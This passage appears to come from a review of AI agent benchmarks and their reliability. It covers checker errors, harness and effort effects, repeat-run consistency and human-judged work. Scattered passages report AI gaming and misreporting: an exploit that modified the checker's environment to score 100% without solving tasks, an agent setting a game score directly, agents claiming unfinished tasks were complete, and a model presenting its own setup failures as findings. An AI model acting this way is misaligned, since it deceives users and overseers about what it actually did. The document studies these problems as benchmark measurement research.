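The results are weak evidence that checking is a bigger problem than planning. The two stages differ by only five runs, and the two models agreed only modestly on causes (kappa 0.41). Repeated actions also appear under both headings. They count as a feedback error if the agent has a workable plan but doesn't notice that a click did nothing, and as a planning error if it can't think of another approach. Judges have to infer which happened from the agent's written reasoning. The two kinds of repetition together account for 56 of the 122 failures (46%),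 a total that doesn't depend on how judges divide them.

The low share for execution may understate how much trouble agents have seeing the screen. An agent that clicks slightly beside a button 20 times has made a grounding error, but the error could count as a feedback failure because the agent should have noticed that nothing happened. Either better aim or closer attention to the result would have prevented the failure.

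Gan and colleagues also found many loops. They classified 102 failed GPT-5.5 runs, and the most common cause was scrolling up and down without finding anything new, which accounted for 32. Unfinished exploration and premature answers caused 13 each, and invalid actions caused nine. Loops caused 44 of the failures, or 43%, when repeated actions, repeated searches and going back and forth between pages are counted along with the scrolling.

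After every action, the harness prompted these agents to compare the result with what they had intended and to update a written record of their progress. Loops were still the largest group of failures, so a prompt to check each action isn't enough by itself to prevent them. The progress records could also be wrong, and in seven failed runs the agent reported that the task was 100% complete.

GPT-5.5's main problem looked different on OSWorld 2.0, where it usually stopped too soon or wrongly declared success. Part of the difference comes from labelling, because a run on OSWorld 2.0 could have several labels, while both audits assigned one main cause per failure. An agent that looped and then gave up would count only as looping in the audits. The tasks and harnesses also differed, and this may affect which mistakes a model makes.

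Dong and colleagues suggest that software could detect the most common failure with little overhead by checking for actions repeated while the screen stays the same. They haven't tested this, and a simple version would raise false alarms whenever a page was slow to load.

### Undeserved passes

Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures, so their corrections can only raise a score. They couldn't detect cases where a checker passes wrong or incomplete work.

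Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, had experts judge both passes and failures. This is the collection from which Dong and colleagues took 93 of their runs. The experts agreed with 83.8% of the official checkers' passes, so about one pass in six was undeserved. The checkers passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. For every 100 successful runs, then, the checkers recorded about 67 passes, of which 11 were undeserved. On balance, these tests understated what the agents could do. (Using a model as the judge instead tended to produce the opposite problem, because the models were too lenient.)

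The findings that a checker misses 44% of successful runs and that only 10.7% of recorded failures are wrong can both be true if most runs really do fail. With the rates that Lù and colleagues found, a true success rate of around 21% would produce the 10.7% figure.

At higher scores, undeserved passes matter more. If 16.2% of passes and 10.7% of failures were wrong, correcting them would raise a recorded score of 20.6% to 25.8% but lower a score of 83.5% to 71.7%. The two errors would cancel out at a recorded score of about 40%.

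The second correction is almost certainly too large for OSWorld. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), reviewers checked every OSWorld-Verified run that the test's scripts had passed and found no undeserved passes, but they did find correct work among the failures. One agent had saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only names such as "Huashan Mountain.jpg" and "Mount Hua.jpg". Another had added a spreadsheet column at position D, but the script checked only column C.

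Undeserved passes have been a much more serious problem in other tests. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular tests. In seven, the scoring didn't reliably show whether the agent had completed the task. Seven of the ten also had flawed tasks, such as ones that allowed shortcuts or were impossible to complete.

Their clearest example is the airline part of τ-bench, the predecessor of the τ²-bench test used in the planning experiments. In 38% of its tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and refuse, and the checker confirms that the database hasn't changed. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it scored 38%. An agent built on GPT-4o, which tried to help the customers, scored about 35%.

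In WebArena, the judge model passed some wrong answers. One task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer was 63 minutes. The judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and eight for the drive, a total of 53. Zhu, Jin and colleagues estimate that such problems raised WebArena scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points, less than the increase of 5.5 to 8.5 points that Gan and colleagues got from correcting failures. The two corrections come from different agents and sets of tasks, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give a reliable net figure.

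Even careful expert review can miss such problems. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 programming tasks for a test called SWE-bench Verified and discarded more than two-thirds of them. A year later, 26 of the 500 tasks in the final set still had tests that accepted wrong solutions. The paper also cites an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. It worked because the official checker ran its tests in an environment that the agent could modify and accepted their output without verifying it.

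A flaw in a test doesn't always change a result. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a medical test in which a tool reports that it has written a record when it hasn't, and the checker accepts that report as evidence. The same audit found a faulty tool in a telecom test, but no verdict changed because no reference solution used the tool in the situation where it went wrong.

### Repairing WebArena and OSWorld

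*WebArena Verified* (2025) is a repaired version of WebArena, based on a review of all 812 tasks. It clarifies vague instructions and replaces the original checker, which often looked only for a certain string in the answer. The new checker treats "Jan" and "January" as the same month, for example, and uses the record of network traffic to determine what the agent did on the site.

The repairs address both kinds of error. In some of the original tasks, an agent that had to retrieve data could pass just by reaching the right page. The new version, described in ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation, also requires the agent to state what kind of task it performed and return the data in a fixed format. For the one agent the developers tested, false negatives fell by about 11%. If that is a relative reduction, most of the false negatives remained. The fixed format could also introduce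 a few new ones, although ServiceNow argues that current models rarely get the format wrong.

WebArena now has more than one version, so a score means little unless its source specifies which one was used. *Surfer 2* (2025) separately corrected 71 WebArena tasks with wrong labels. *Web$hell* (2026) ran only 789 of the 812 tasks in WebArena Verified because a necessary copy of Wikipedia couldn't be downloaded. The hard subset of WebArena Verified has also grown, from 137 tasks to 258.

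In a 2025 review of OSWorld's 361 tasks, Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10%, which it considered normal for an AI benchmark. One checker was too strict because it required a car rental to start and end at noon when the user had given only the dates. Another was too lenient. When a user asked the agent to zoom out a little because the spreadsheet cells were too big, the checker would have accepted any lower setting, even an unreadable 10% zoom.

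Many other tasks were merely ambiguous. One asked the agent to align "the first textbox" on each of three slides, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, several text boxes were also grouped into a single object. One of the two reviewers thought the task too ambiguous to be fair, while the other thought an agent could reasonably guess what the user wanted. Disagreements like this may help explain why the judges in Dong and colleagues' audit often reached different verdicts.

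About 10% of OSWorld's tasks also relied on live websites. Zhu, Jin and colleagues reported that by mid-2025, changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. They estimated that this lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, the estimate implies that the agent would have passed all of the broken tasks. Even then, its score on the whole test would have fallen by less than four points.

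In July 2025, the OSWorld team released OSWorld-Verified, which changed most of the instructions and checkers. By the time of Epoch AI's review, the team had changed another 10% of the instructions. The corrections were useful, but they make it hard to tell how much of a later rise in scores came from better agents. The scores also measure more than skill with a mouse and a screen. Epoch AI found that an agent could do about 15% of the tasks with typed commands alone, and could replace much of the clicking with code in another 30%.

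The best agents may now be close to the highest score the test can meaningfully measure. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, lists the top system at 90.2% and Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. If 10% of the tasks were still invalid and no agent could pass them, the maximum would be about 90%. The real limit is less clear because the team has repaired some flawed tasks and agents can pass others when the checker is lenient. But a gap of a few points between leading agents could easily come from how they handle the flawed tasks.

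### Looking up the answers

An agent can also pass every check by finding the answer instead of working it out, a problem called contamination. It can happen during training, if the model has seen the tasks and their solutions, or during the test, if the agent can search the web. OSWorld's files are public, so an agent could in principle download the finished document that the checker expects, though Epoch AI knew of no case of an agent doing this.

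A checker that looks only at the final file can't detect this contamination, because the file is correct. Dong and colleagues recommend blocking outside access in tests that run on their own copies of websites. When a task requires searching the live web, they instead suggest dating the task and recording every page the agent opens. Contamination only raises scores, so it can't explain why scores on long tasks are low, but it could make the agents look more capable than they are.

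## The same model under different software, effort and repeats

Even with a perfect checker, a score depends on the harness, on the effort setting and on which attempt the tester happened to record.

### 62.7% or 99.9%

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 test with one harness and 99.9% with another. The test consists of small puzzle games without instructions. As the ARC Prize Foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and on each turn presses one of a few keys, undoes a move or selects a cell. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Every game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so outside knowledge helps little. People can solve all the games, while leading models scored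 below 1% in March.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. *Schema* (2026), a study that used the games, explains that later levels count for more and that the penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level gets about a quarter of the credit for it. A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that Astra finished 62.7% of the games.

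OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem with the standard harness in July, using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and the brief notes written with them, but it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of dropping its oldest messages. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

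ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the same kind of comparison for Astra, on games that aren't public. ARC Prize ran both harnesses, though people often call the second one OpenAI's own. That harness, the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that OpenAI offers to developers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard harness: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
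|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. When the effort setting is the same, the gap between the standard harness and the adapter ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort. Effort changed the score a lot with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter, so a tester who used only one would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about effort.

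### An ability revealed, or work moved out of the model?

OpenAI thinks the standard harness understated what its models can do. The company trains them to build on their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, keep that reasoning. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this interpretation, but the change it proposed does seem to remove an obstacle, since neither of the two settings supplies a game's rules or moves.

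The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, takes the opposite view. ARC Prize is more measured. Its standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game but leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, and believes that a future AGI should succeed under these conditions. With the adapter, OpenAI's software takes over part of the job of deciding what to write down, and outsiders can't read the reasoning it carries forward.

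The headline goes too far. Sol scored only 38.3% with much the same memory features, so they don't produce a near-perfect score by themselves. This comparison is rough because Sol played the public games. With the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which better record-keeping can't achieve unless the model has understood the game. Still, the 62.7% does reflect a real weakness, because Astra played much worse when it had to choose which of its own conclusions to save.

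The bottom row of the table suggests that losing private reasoning wasn't the whole problem. If the "none" setting turns that reasoning off, the adapter had none to preserve, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of the gain must then come from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation. "None" might have beaten "low" with the standard harness because a model that can't think privately may put more of its thinking into notes that the harness keeps.

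Other harnesses move much more of the work into software. ARC Prize also ran Astra in one called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a winning entry in which a small open model treats every game as a programming problem. A score from such a system reflects both the model and its programs, although the model had to write the programs.

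The result has limited relevance to vision because OpenAI gave the model each frame as text in its tests. It is more relevant to long desktop tasks, where an agent also has to keep what it has learned over hundreds of actions.

### Five harnesses and a hundred everyday tasks

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case, with unfamiliar games and a harness that discarded the model's reasoning. Harnesses in everyday use make less difference on average. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them on 100 tasks modelled on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) announced the first results in November, from 12 models and 53,100 runs. A December revision of the paper covers 19 models and 84,600 runs. Several companies and universities worked on the project with the OpenClaw Foundation,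 which makes one of the five harnesses.

A typical task has a request of about 43 words and a workspace of 188 files, including e-mails, calendars, receipts and saved web pages, some of them outdated or misleading. The agents work through typed commands and direct connections to programs, so they don't have to find buttons on a screen. For 90 of the tasks, a model judges each run against a list of requirements, and the run passes only if it meets all of them. Code tests grade the other ten.

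In one task, the agent has to pick a restaurant for a group dinner. A saved page lists one bistro as open, but an e-mail shows that it has a private booking that evening. Another restaurant has a table, but at a branch that is too far away. The agents chose the right place in 828 of 846 runs, but only 220 runs passed. In 518 of the 626 failed runs, the only fault was that the agent's note didn't name all the files behind the decision. Failing these runs is fair because the user had asked for those files, though many people would have been satisfied with the choice of restaurant.

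The table gives single-attempt pass rates for eight of the models. The harness columns average over three effort settings, and the effort columns average over the five harnesses.

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes | OpenClaw | Pi | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 65.3% | 60.1% | 64.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 63.0% | 60.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 61.0% | 60.6% | 63.5% |
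| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 63.6% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 62.6% | 59.4% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 56.6% | 56.8% | 60.6% | 59.6% | 60.6% | 50.5% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.1% | 63.7% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.6% | 60.4% | 56.3% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 38.1% | 49.4% | 44.6% | 48.7% | 56.0% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.6% | 45.1% | 49.3% | 49.3% | 45.4% | 38.3% | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41.9% | 37.4% | 36.9% | 37.4% | 35.9% | 29.8% | 48.9% |

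GPT-6 Astra has the highest average, at 62.5%. Changing the model affected scores far more than changing the harness. The median gap between the best and worst model in the same harness was 47.9 points, while the median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 8.3. Chance alone would probably produce a gap of two or three points between the best and worst of five harnesses, judging by how much scores varied between attempts.

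Among the five leading models, however, the gap between harnesses (9.6 points) is larger than the gap between models (7.9 points). This is partly because Koc and colleagues picked those five for their high scores, so their scores were bound to be close. But anyone choosing between the leading models is also comparing models with similar scores, so the harness can matter as much as the model.

No harness was best for every model. The harnesses' average scores were close, ranging from 42.2% to 44.7% across the 18 models that ran in all five, because gains for some models cancelled losses for others. A company's own harness wasn't reliably the best for its models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best in Anthropic's Claude Code, but Claude Fable 5.2 did better in Hermes, and GPT-6.2 Astra did better in three other harnesses than in OpenAI's Codex. The company harnesses did have an advantage on the Terminal-Bench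 2.1 leaderboard, an older test of command-line work. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in the test's own harness, and Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in the test's own harness.

Some of the larger gaps seem to come from breakdowns rather than differences in how well the agent worked. Muse Wonder Full failed every requirement in 18.9% of its Claude Code runs but in none of its Pi or Codex runs. Koc and colleagues take such a failure as a rough sign that the agent delivered nothing. Gemini 4 Carbon failed every requirement in about 13% of its runs in both Pi and Claude Code, its two worst harnesses. Without those runs, the gap between its best and worst harness would shrink from 9.6 points to about four. The published results don't show whether the agent, the harness or the connection to the model caused these failures.

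Harnesses differed more in cost than in results. GPT-6 Astra cost an estimated $0.60 per run in Pi and $1.94 in OpenClaw, but scored three points higher in Pi.

### How much more effort helps

Eighteen of the 19 models scored higher at their highest effort setting than at their lowest, but the gains ranged from less than one point for Muse Wonder Full to 19 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks fourth in the overall averages but first when every model runs at its highest setting. In Pi, its score rose from 48.7% to 70.0%, a bigger change than the gap between its average score and Claude Opus 5.5's.

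Gemini 4 Carbon was the exception. Its average fell by 4.1 points, mostly because of a drop from 61.3% to 46.0% in Pi, one of the two harnesses where many of its runs seem to have delivered nothing. The decline may therefore reflect a problem with running this model in Pi more than any harm from thinking longer.

Effort had mixed effects on OSWorld 2.0 too, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned more partial credit at maximum effort but didn't complete more tasks. Testers also can't always separate the effects of effort from those of the harness. Epoch AI notes that some harnesses set or adjust the effort level in ways testers can't see or correct.

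### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

All these scores are averages over single attempts. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, the test of customer-service agents, popularised a way to describe what happens over several. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Their own measure, pass^k, is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

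pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

For a model that succeeds 80% of the time, pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or 32.8%, while pass@5 is 99.97%. This is the compounding formula again, with attempts in place of steps. But tasks usually differ in difficulty, and the same average can hide very different agents:

| Agent with an 80% average | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 80% of the time | 99.97% | 32.8% |
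| Half of the tasks always succeed, and half succeed 60% of the time | 99.5% | 53.9% |
| Four in five tasks always succeed, and the rest never do | 80% | 80% |

Testers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as the number of ways to choose *k* of the successful runs, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of all the runs. With eight successes in ten runs and *k* = 5, the estimate is 56/252, or 22.2%. Raising the observed 80% to the fifth power would give a higher figure, and on average that method overstates reliability.

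In the paper that introduced the measure, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight of eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 2%.

GPT-6 Astra shows a similar pattern on ShellBench. It passed 62.5% of single attempts, and in three tries it passed 75.1% of tasks at least once and 48.8% every time. If all the tasks had been equally hard, those last two figures would have been about 95% and 24%. The results imply that about a third of its failures came on tasks it completed on another try, in the same harness and at the same effort. Koc says the model grading the runs may account for some of this variation. In a check of 278 verdicts, the grading model's matched people's 89.9% of the time.

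The right measure depends on whether someone can recognise a good result. A programmer with tests that identify a correct solution can run an agent several times and keep the one that works, so pass@k is the relevant measure. If nobody checks the results, pass^k is closer to what the user experiences. The AgentVista experiment showed that the two can differ widely, since Gemini 3 Flash often produced a correct answer among 16 tries but failed to pick it.

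### A steady average over unsteady tasks

Repeating a whole test usually gives almost the same score, but an agent's results on individual tasks can still change. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that use tools with images, the standard deviation of the success rate over three complete runs was 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6. In *AgentLens* (2026), GLM-5.1's overall score on a test of coding agents had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale over five runs. Yet it passed only 15 of the 32 scenarios every time and failed one every time. Its results on the other 16 changed from run to run, but the changes mostly cancelled out in the overall score.

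Differences between repeated runs don't average out for someone who has only one task to do. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, includes an expense-claim task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A leaderboard built from single runs could have ranked either model first on this task.

A steady average doesn't make a score precise either, because a different set of tasks might have given a different result. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates this variation between tasks from the variation between repeated runs, and GPT-6 Astra's ShellBench results give an idea of the size of each. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of everyday requests, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 4.8 points with one run per task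 and 4.2 with three. More runs could not bring it below about 3.8, so adding tasks would help more than repeating them.

### Why the same agent fails the second time

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied why an agent can complete a task in one run and fail it in another. On OSWorld, the test of short desktop tasks, an agent using GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. The researchers tested three explanations for this gap.

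The simplest possible cause of differences between runs was chance in how the model chooses its words. Removing it for three smaller open models raised the share of tasks completed in three runs out of three from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. All three still completed some tasks in only some runs. Giving each model a fixed plan to reuse in every run brought no consistent further improvement.

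Unclear instructions mattered more, at least for GPT-5. The researchers rewrote the tasks using the checker's script, so the agent knew what would count as success. In a separate experiment, they let the agent retry up to five times. After each failure, they told it either what was wrong or only that it had failed. The table gives the share of tasks completed in all three runs.

| Conditions | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
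|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop in two of the runs | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only of failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Unclear test instructions therefore cause some of the agents' apparent unreliability. If an instruction has two sensible readings and the checker accepts only one, an agent that alternates between them will seem to succeed at random. But even with clearer instructions, GPT-5 failed at least once in three runs on 42% of the tasks. The retry results are best cases, because few users would notice and explain every failure.

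The third explanation was that an agent picks different plans on different runs, and some plans are more fragile than others. Refining a plan over two rounds raised GPT-5's share from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%, but lowered Claude's by one percentage point. Variation in plans seems to matter for only some models.

### Are newer agents more reliable?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues found that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each five times on both τ-bench and GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and working with files. Their twelve measures of reliability cover consistency, robustness to changed conditions, how well an agent predicts its own failures, and safety. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability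 improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

Most models coped well when a tool returned an error, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instruction. Newer models reported confidence closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA they weren't noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong. For example, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time could report 70% confidence in every answer, which would match its success rate but wouldn't help identify the wrong answers.

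The finding on consistency depends partly on the formula. Rabanser and colleagues average

(2*p* − 1)²

over the tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half of the time scores 0. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now completes it half of the time has become more useful, but its consistency on that task has dropped from 1 to 0. This may be one reason why smaller models often looked as consistent as larger ones, or more so.

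*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about stronger models. It gave two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, three attempts at finding the cause of each of a set of system failures. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 points higher for Sol, but the share solved on some attempts and not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra had mixed results in 26% of cases, compared with 33% across all the models. So the claim that better models aren't more reliable seems too strong. The improvement appears to depend on the kind of task, and Rabanser and colleagues tested only two kinds, each with one harness.

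### Code instead of clicks

An agent with a choice of tools can often finish a screen task without using the screen. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that this hides a basic weakness. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Opus model each bought a train ticket by sending a request directly to the booking system, and GPT-5.5 combined two images by writing a program instead of using the image editor. In a browser game, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to directly set its score to 150.

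Steelman Labs says that models do this because they can't use an interface as a person does. It cites WebGames, a set of simple web tasks that need ordinary reaction time and mouse control, on which people succeed more than 95% of the time and models do far worse. The company argues that working around a button takes more computing than clicking it, can have side effects that the software's designers didn't plan for, and is impossible in some programs. It has a stake in this argument because it is developing a separate model to handle the clicking.

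Some of Steelman Labs' claims are too broad. It says that agents bypassed most of the tasks, which was roughly true of GPT-5.5 but not of Opus 4.7. Avoiding the screen didn't make GPT-5.5 use many tokens, either. It used far fewer than Opus 4.7 for about the same partial score, though the two models may differ in other ways. In the December test of office work in a browser, where agents could only click and type, the leading models were nearly perfect. The Steelman Labs argument dates from July and now applies better to moving or fast-changing screens than to ordinary menus and forms.

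The natural reply is that users care about the result. Someone who wants a train ticket doesn't mind how the agent booked it, and people themselves use keyboard shortcuts and scripts to avoid tedious clicking. OSWorld 2.0 also scores runs by their results.

That reply works only when the shortcut gives the user the same result. A game score the agent typed in is useless to someone who wanted the game played. GPT-5.5's finished pictures looked like the requested slide animation but left the user with nothing to edit. A direct request to a booking system might skip a page of conditions the user would have wanted to see. A test can cover such cases with explicit requirements, but its designers have to anticipate them.

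Whether an agent works through code or the screen matters more when measuring what a model can do. A run completed in code is weak evidence that the agent could have used the screen, so a high score on a desktop test may partly reflect programming skill. But even on ShellBench, which has no screen, the best agents fail almost four runs in ten, and better clicking would not prevent those failures.

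## Work judged by people who would use it

Most of the tests so far check an agent's work against requirements written in advance. A manager or client can accept a good solution that nobody foresaw, or reject a file that meets every written requirement but isn't good enough to use. But human judges are slow and expensive, so there are few such studies, and some are very small.

### A new hire's tasks at Epoch AI

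In November 2026, Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead its index of general AI capability.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give examples of such failures from an October round with slightly older models. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had about the same context as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account, and got one attempt per task with no human help.

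In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored AI models against the requirements Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of requirements met. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or revised all of the work if a person had submitted it. They also warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met mainly the easier requirements.

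In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The work would have passed a check that required only a finished report.

In a design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's style but made a graph too crowded to read easily, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. The leading models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at learning a pattern from examples or making judgements. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out.

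Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small sample, and with a single attempt at each, a model's score could easily have been a few points higher or lower. The standard also depends partly on house style, and if the graders knew which work came from a model, they may have looked harder for faults. But the faulty experiment would have misled anyone who relied on it, so the graders' taste or bias can't account for that failure.

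### Freelance projects in design, video and 3D

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of media, with projects in 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced it in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI led the work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index's 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each.

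Each project has a client's brief, any files the client supplied, and the work of a paid professional. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. The table combines the first scores, as listed in UNU's *Beyond the Hype*, with later ones from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

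| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (first results) | 1.7% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (first results) | 2.1% | 5 |
| Manus (first results) | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |

The Decoder reports 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. With 240 projects, the 95% interval for Fable 5 is about 12% to 21%. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could be.

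Better models are only part of the reason for the rise. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety also gave the agents a better harness, with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise the work. The first agent revised its work until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. The center says the critic helped because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, but it doesn't say by how much. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because its tokens cost more.

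The failures in the first results were often basic. According to a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article, 45.6% of the failures involved work below a professional standard, and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed deliverables. Better checking would probably help an agent that leaves out a file more than one that delivers everything but draws badly.

The newer agents' faults can be harder to see. In one project, the client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. In another project, the client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator.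 Its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, so the picture didn't show the room the agent had designed.

The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens a project's files in real applications and decides whether a client would accept them. The developers adjusted its threshold so that it passed about as much of four older systems' work as human evaluators did. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while the human evaluators passed 6.3% and 8.3%. For GPT-5.5, the judge must have accepted at least 28 projects that people rejected.

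The audits of WebArena and OSWorld mostly found the opposite error, in which scripts rejected correct work. The center thinks its judge passed too much work because judging a 3D model properly requires operating the 3D program and noticing flaws, and agents are still weak at both. The judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order, so it can help track progress between rounds of human grading.

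The agents also did no worse on projects that took professionals longer, which doesn't fit the pattern behind METR's time horizons. An expert may quickly transcribe music that the agent can't transcribe at all, while an agent can do in minutes some programming that takes a person hours. Each model succeeded on so few projects that the trend is uncertain, but success shows no sign of falling steeply with project length the way it does on software tasks.

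### Models against professionals

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, gives a much more favourable picture. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, and each task takes a professional seven hours on average. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and ranks two unlabelled deliverables, one from a model and one from a human professional.

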